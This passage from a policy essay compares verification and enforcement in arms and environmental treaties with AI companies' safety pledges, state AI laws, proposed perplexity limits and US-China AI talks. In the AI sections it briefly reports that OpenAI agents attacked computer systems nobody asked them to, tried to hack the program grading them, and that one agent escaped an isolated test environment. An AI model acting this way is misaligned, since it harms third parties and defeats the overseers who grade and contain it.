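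Air samples largely avoid the transparency-security trade-off, because a monitoring station in one country can detect a neighbour's CFCs without learning anything about its defences. But they can't always show whether a factory broke the rules, because companies are still allowed to make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, and some of those CFCs leak. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* examines such emissions. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

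The size of the ozone hole is a poor guide to cheating because it also depends on the weather. The American agency NOAA (2026) attributes this year's greater ozone loss to the weather. Members therefore rely on long series of measurements. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

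### Kyoto had targets but weak penalties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. One influential estimate, which Sunstein cites, put the cost to the United States at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion if everyone complied, or nothing if it acted alone. On these figures the United States would have been worse off with everyone complying than with no treaty, so Kyoto wasn't a prisoner's dilemma for it. The United States never ratified the protocol, and non-members faced no trade ban. China and India joined but had no limits to meet. Russia's limit equalled its 1990 emissions, although it was already emitting about 30 per cent less. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 in the next period, but Barrett points out that it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to join again. Canada was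 about 30 percentage points above its target in 2005 and announced in 2011 that it would leave.

In a 2008 reply to Sunstein, the lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison played down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change, and that cost-benefit analysis was unreliable. The second objection matters more for Kyoto because estimates of climate damage vary enormously with the weight given to future generations and possible catastrophes. Sunstein's explanation requires only that American politicians believed the treaty was a bad bargain, and the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against accepting a treaty of this kind. But his explanation can't show whether they believed this because of the estimates or because of pressure from industry.

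### A ban on biological weapons without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. It has 189 members, and no independent body inspects them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The United States had already given up its germ weapons in 1969. Its officials thought that germs were unreliable on the battlefield, that nuclear weapons were enough of a deterrent, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help weaker countries. A government that sees little to gain from cheating can accept a treaty without much checking.

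Soviet leaders judged the military value differently. Soon after signing the treaty, they secretly expanded their programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

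Some of the Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If their superiors believed this, better information might have made them more willing to stop, as in an assurance game. But the superiors may also have used the suspicion to justify weapons they wanted anyway.

In the 1990s, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft protocol required countries to declare certain laboratories and admit visitors, and provided for investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and could expose companies' secrets and American defences against biological weapons. The same fermenter can produce vaccine or anthrax, and its operators can clean it before inspectors arrive. Visits frequent and intrusive enough to catch this would reveal a great deal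 about legitimate work. But the United States also had its own interests to protect, so its objections don't prove that a useful system was impossible.

Countries set up another working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention. When the group met in Geneva in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Guterres also credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. Its effect is hard to judge, because germ weapons can infect the attacker's own side and few countries had used them even before the ban.

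### Chemical weapons and the limits of inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the inspections that the biological treaty lacks. Members declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check them. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, where the host can cover equipment unrelated to the treaty to limit the military and commercial secrets they might learn. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

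Eight countries together declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these stocks in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Most armies gave up little they valued, since soldiers can protect themselves from gas, the wind can blow it back, and explosives are usually more useful. Large stockpiles are also hard to hide and take years to destroy, so members could watch one another's progress.

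Syria's government had more to gain from chemical weapons because it was fighting a civil war it might lose and could use them against unprotected people. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Syria then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin again in 2017 and had dropped chlorine in several other attacks. Chlorine is too common in industry and water treatment to have been removed from the country.

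These breaches were detected, but in 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a small penalty for a government whose survival was at stake. Better verification would have done little to deter Syria unless other countries had also been willing to punish it severely.

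Inspectors can watch a country destroy thousands of tonnes of nerve agent, but they have little chance of finding the small amount needed to kill one person. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its declared stocks of chemical weapons. The following year, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in England. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories that it says helped to develop Novichok and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026).

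### When scientists hold back

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria related to those in the human gut, but postponed the experiment when colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that the signatories considered most dangerous. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

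No scientist is known to have broken the pause. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their leaders knew one another and relied on the same funders and journals. The pause delayed their work by a few months, during which they could do other experiments. A scientist who cheated would also have had to publish the results to get credit, which would have revealed the cheating. Participants could therefore trust one another without inspections.

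None of this applied to secret military laboratories, which don't need to publish. The Soviet weapons programme later used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The pause also lasted only about seven months, and the researchers who joined it expected to resume their work, so it is much weaker evidence that researchers would give up a valuable technology for good.

Scientists have been less successful at restraining heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2015 an international summit declared that using it to create a child would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved questions of safety and society had broadly agreed to its use. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He had kept the work secret from most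 of his colleagues until after the birth. He may have expected fame, but scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for countries to pledge not to allow births from germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, but no treaty followed. *Germline genome editing* points out that countries disagree about the ethics of the technique. Many countries already ban the practice, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead. A single breach also undermines restraint less than it would with a dangerous germ, because the main physical risk is to the child. Commercial interest may be harder to contain. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced it had raised $30 million to study heritable editing, and three professional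 and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium.

Mirror-image bacteria could threaten everyone. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. They thought it would take at least ten years to make one.

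Some of those who signed had been working towards mirror cells, and the biologist Kate Adamala gave up her research on them. They sacrificed little, since the bacteria were years away and chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without a living cell. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which earlier steps to restrict. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, could help produce drugs but would also remove a major obstacle to building the whole organism. As the useful research gets closer to the dangerous research, scientists will have to give up more to avoid the danger. A single laboratory that disagreed could also cause a disaster.

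### What statistics say about treaties

A few well-known cases could give a misleading impression of treaties in general. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties on subjects including human rights, the environment, security and trade, and combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to. In the other fields, enforcement was the only feature negotiators could control that seemed able to make treaties more effective. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites this finding as a reason to doubt treaties without enforcement.

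An example from Barrett suggests why trade might be different. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The European Union could aim its tariffs at the United States alone, which is impossible when the punishment is more pollution, because pollution also harms other countries.

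The finding on enforcement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because governments choose which treaties carry penalties. If they accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, enforcement would look more effective than it is. If they insist on penalties mainly when the temptation to cheat is strong, it would look less effective than it is. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

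Membership raises a similar problem. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that some governments ratify human rights treaties with no intention of keeping them, perhaps to avoid criticism or to gain admission to an international organisation, and that statistical results in this field vary with the treaty and the method. Comparing members with non-members can also miss a treaty's greatest successes. Once every country had joined the Montreal Protocol, there were no outsiders to compare, and even a country that had stayed out could have bought the new refrigerants. So few countries have ever used biological weapons, with or without a treaty, that researchers have almost no cases to study.

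## What AI companies have pledged and done

In 1974 eleven biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off their riskiest DNA experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, made a similar appeal to AI companies in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading company stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month. These decisions are consistent if he wanted everyone to pause but didn't expect them to.

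Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so companies would have had no good use for the extra time.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. None of the commitments limited how fast a company could work, so breaking one might save a company money but wouldn't help it beat its rivals. The legal threat was indirect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC),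 which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive the public, and ignoring a public promise may count as deception.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero doesn't prove a company broke its promise, because a company with good security may not want to help thieves by describing it. Governments have refused arms inspections for much the same reason.

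OpenAI also made a more precise promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Outsiders found out only because people who knew the team's work talked to a journalist.

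At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each would set the level at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can revise its framework. A company may therefore keep its promises because it promised little, as Downs and colleagues suspected of states that comply with treaties.

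Even a clear lapse can be hard to establish. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public but did not publish a safety report until some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it had kept them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

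In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side has a reason to keep cooperating because the other could otherwise stop. OpenAI's clause is a weaker deterrent, because looser safeguards would hurt the public much more than the rival. The clause could also spread lax safeguards from one company to others. Suppose four companies have safeguards rated 10 and one drops to 4. The other three could each drop to 5 and still be more careful than the company at 4.

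Anthropic made a stronger promise in September 2023, when it adopted a policy that committed it to stop training more powerful models if it didn't have the safeguards they required. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic said that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. In its new policy, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular reports on risk.

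Tan's model of a shared disaster supports this reasoning if a rival is certain to build an equally dangerous system anyway. But in Gan's model, when one of three companies held back alone, it achieved about 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a rule for all three would bring.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. In a November 2026 statement, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, cited Anthropic's change of policy and called the company "not a safe AI company". The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Rivals can reasonably conclude that a company may withdraw a promise to stop unilaterally before it has to keep it.

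### From a staff statement to the chief executives

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the growing use of AI to do AI research. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control its pace.

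John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish common knowledge. Companies in an assurance game need to know that the others would also slow down, and a public list of names helps with that. But the signatories asked only for the option of slowing down, and their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly building its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's chair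 Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay or its direction within nine hours.

Such endorsements are weak evidence of what a company will do. Even a company that plans to press ahead gains if its rivals hold back, so it also has a reason to endorse restraint.

Amodei committed Anthropic to one immediate step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can take this step alone because being watched doesn't slow it down. Anthropic left limits on speed to an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and eventually to one that included rivals such as China.

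Both companies have nevertheless held back a little on their own. OpenAI says that after one of its agents escaped from an isolated test environment in September, it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Neither company would have done this in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. But the delays may have been partly in each company's own interest, since another escape could have been expensive and embarrassing.

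### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Unlike states, which can sign a treaty to build fewer missiles, companies may break the law by agreeing to produce less. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts treat a pact among competitors to restrict output much like a pact to raise prices. An agreement to delay better AI models could count as restricting output, because customers would wait longer for a better product.

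Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition. Judges have reason to be wary, since companies can also collude to avoid safety measures. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

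Antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone and competitors to lobby together for a law that slows them all. Competitors can also write technical safety standards together, though courts may examine whether these restrict competition too much. But an offer to slow down if a rival does the same, which is the natural first move in an assurance game, could count as an illegal invitation to collude.

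On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. To win, they would have to prove that the companies had actually agreed, because similar public statements are not enough. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

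### The White House Accord and the state laws

On 29 September leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before there is a common standard to audit against. An auditor paid by the company it audits may also hesitate to report bad news. As Gan notes, the accord lets each company choose its own speed, so companies can race each other without breaking it.

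Three American states have made some safety measures compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026). In 2028 Illinois will become the first state to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

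These laws largely avoid the participation problem Barrett found in treaties, which countries can decline to sign. An AI company can't opt out of California's law without giving up business there. The law also makes some promises binding, because a company that ignores its own published framework can be fined.

But a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law may also encourage companies to promise less. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers. The three laws let the public punish secrecy and broken promises, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI.

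Congress could also override the states. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on both points, though he is otherwise a critic of Amodei's strategy.

### Finding something to limit

Two proposals for limits appeared on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development. VandeHei and Allen report that he suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

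A company could gain a lot by ignoring a rule to wait 90 days before using a new model. Suppose the model doubles the speed of research. A company that secretly used it during the wait would do 180 days' worth of research in those 90 days. Outsiders wouldn't see this, but evaluators working inside the company might. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or releases because he thinks only a law can make every company comply.

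In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

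They did suggest a measure called perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the week before. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. If it gives the correct word a probability of one eighth each time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

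Pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Companies usually keep their loss figures secret, but Pachocki published OpenAI's even though this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

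Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. But he also argued, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that a limit on loss alone would have three drawbacks. First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The table compares four OpenAI models on an overall capability score, using Kaplan's figures as given by Lorica and by 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

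| Model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Higher than GPT-4.5 |
| o1 | 142.5 | About the same as GPT-4o |
| o3 | 149 | About the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lowest of the four |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best ones, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into improvements the limit didn't cover.

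American and Soviet negotiators met a similar problem in the 1970s, when they limited missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile.

Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model to make its loss look worse without making it less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be enormous because it would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter. An inspector would easily spot this trick, but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary limit on perplexity would help somewhat, though less than other ways of slowing down.

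The third drawback is that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that acts against its makers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, and it has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies would find it harder to cheat on all these measures at once, but they would also have to reveal more to whoever checked them.

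### Do limits protect the leaders?

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to keep out small ones. Audits and evaluators can cost nearly as much for a small company as for a large one. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. A revenue threshold like New York's avoids much of this problem, but it also exempts small developers whose models may be dangerous, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

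Sacks's objection applies better to a fixed wait after each new model than to a common ceiling on capability. A ceiling would stop the leading company first and let the others catch up, so it would be surprising for a leader to want one. A fixed wait would do more to preserve the companies' current order.

In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a poor test of sincerity, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company that wants everyone to slow down still does best by racing until there is a rule. A company that only wanted to shut out competitors could also pause briefly for show. A limit can work even when its supporters have selfish motives. DuPont came to support worldwide limits on CFCs when it could expect to sell the substitutes, and the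 limits worked.

Another view is that competition can make AI safer. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that we judge AI companies as we judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't crashed. Tsoy's model supports this view for faults that drive customers away. But airline passengers hear about crashes and regulators can ground a plane, while customers can't punish a company for dangers in an AI model it hasn't released.

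Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to go faster, as well as to be more careful, by staying near the front. Publishing risk reports can help a company recruit, but a company that slows down and falls far behind may find recruiting harder.

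### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Outsiders normally see what a company releases and what it chooses to publish. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed to report how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. But Amodei concedes that in such reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

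On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

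A faster pace of work could more than offset Anthropic's six-week delay. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, a company working at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year would advance about 1.8 times as far as it used to in a full year. The delay may still have been useful if staff spent the time on safety, but nobody could tell from the announcement alone whether Anthropic was moving faster or slower than before.

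METR could not share most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers speed up. This is a commercial version of the transparency-security trade-off. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such secrecy makes it harder for competitors to keep to an agreed pace, because they can't see one another's unreleased models. METR's assessment also covered only Anthropic, so the company could not learn from it whether its rivals were accelerating too.

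## What governments have agreed on AI

METR could assess Anthropic because the company gave it access. The United States and China have no such arrangement for inspecting each other's AI companies. As of December 2026, they have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but not to limit how fast anyone develops the technology.

### Written and spoken commitments

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without another official round. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue but signed nothing on AI, according to Stan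 (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

When Xi visited Washington in late September, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists an AI dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, with a session in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House's wording on AI, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), was almost the same. But the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese list uses "AI".

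Neither government has explained which incidents would call for using the channel or what each would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If the OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems had broken into a Chinese government network, Beijing might have taken the attack for an American operation. A quick explanation would have helped if OpenAI had told Washington about the incident and Beijing had believed the explanation.

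China and the US held their first session of AI talks in September as part of their trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiators can therefore exchange concessions on trade for concessions on AI, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt the safety talks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention military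 AI.

| | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| **AI dialogue** | Written | Written |
| **Channel for AI incidents** | Written | Written |
| **"Guardrails" for AI** | Spoken by Trump, without details | Not in Xinhua's account |
| **AI under human control** | Spoken by Bessent, about military decisions only | Written, as Xi's own words |

Bessent's wording leaves room for dispute. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower and firmer agreement that humans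 should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts.

### Summits and the United Nations

Other governments have mostly agreed on general principles and on ways to study the problem. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm. They also commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, and it makes no policy recommendations. The report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries and organisations that nominated advisers.

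Companies made their promises on safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. By the time India held the next summit in 2026, the organisers had renamed the "AI Safety Summit" the "AI Impact Summit" and widened the agenda to include access to AI for poorer countries.

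In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. Neither can inspect a laboratory or tell a country what to do. The following month, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

These arrangements have many members but require little of them. Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared American and Chinese policy documents and found shared concerns, such as the reliability of AI systems. These concerns are useful for choosing what to discuss first, but they don't show that either country is willing to slow down because of them.

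### How close the race is

American politicians who speak of an AI race usually mean a race to build the most capable models. China's government has put more weight on getting businesses and public services to use AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But some Chinese companies say they are aiming for AGI, and China's shortage of chips gives its government good reason to emphasise other goals. The government might change its mind if it had more chips.

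The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Trump administration later agreed to license some sales, but Stan reports that the licensed chips still weren't reaching China in September 2026. The United States tightened its limits again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi left the dispute over chips unresolved.

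Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. China has plenty of electricity, but the Chinese company Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

The best openly released Chinese models are only months behind the strongest American ones, a smaller gap than a difference in computing power alone might imply. If a Chinese developer had 7 per cent of its American rival's computing power, and the amount needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, it would need almost two and a half years to match what its rival can train today. Chinese companies can make up some of the difference by renting chips abroad, reading published research and training on the answers of American models. The gap between the models may also be wider than it looks, because American companies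 have stronger models that they haven't released.

Export controls could make a race safer by lengthening the leader's lead, or more dangerous by making the trailing side more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Nobody knows the real values, but if controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Self-sufficiency would also make a later agreement harder to check, because American officials know much more about Nvidia's sales than about Huawei's.

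### Whether talk of a race creates one

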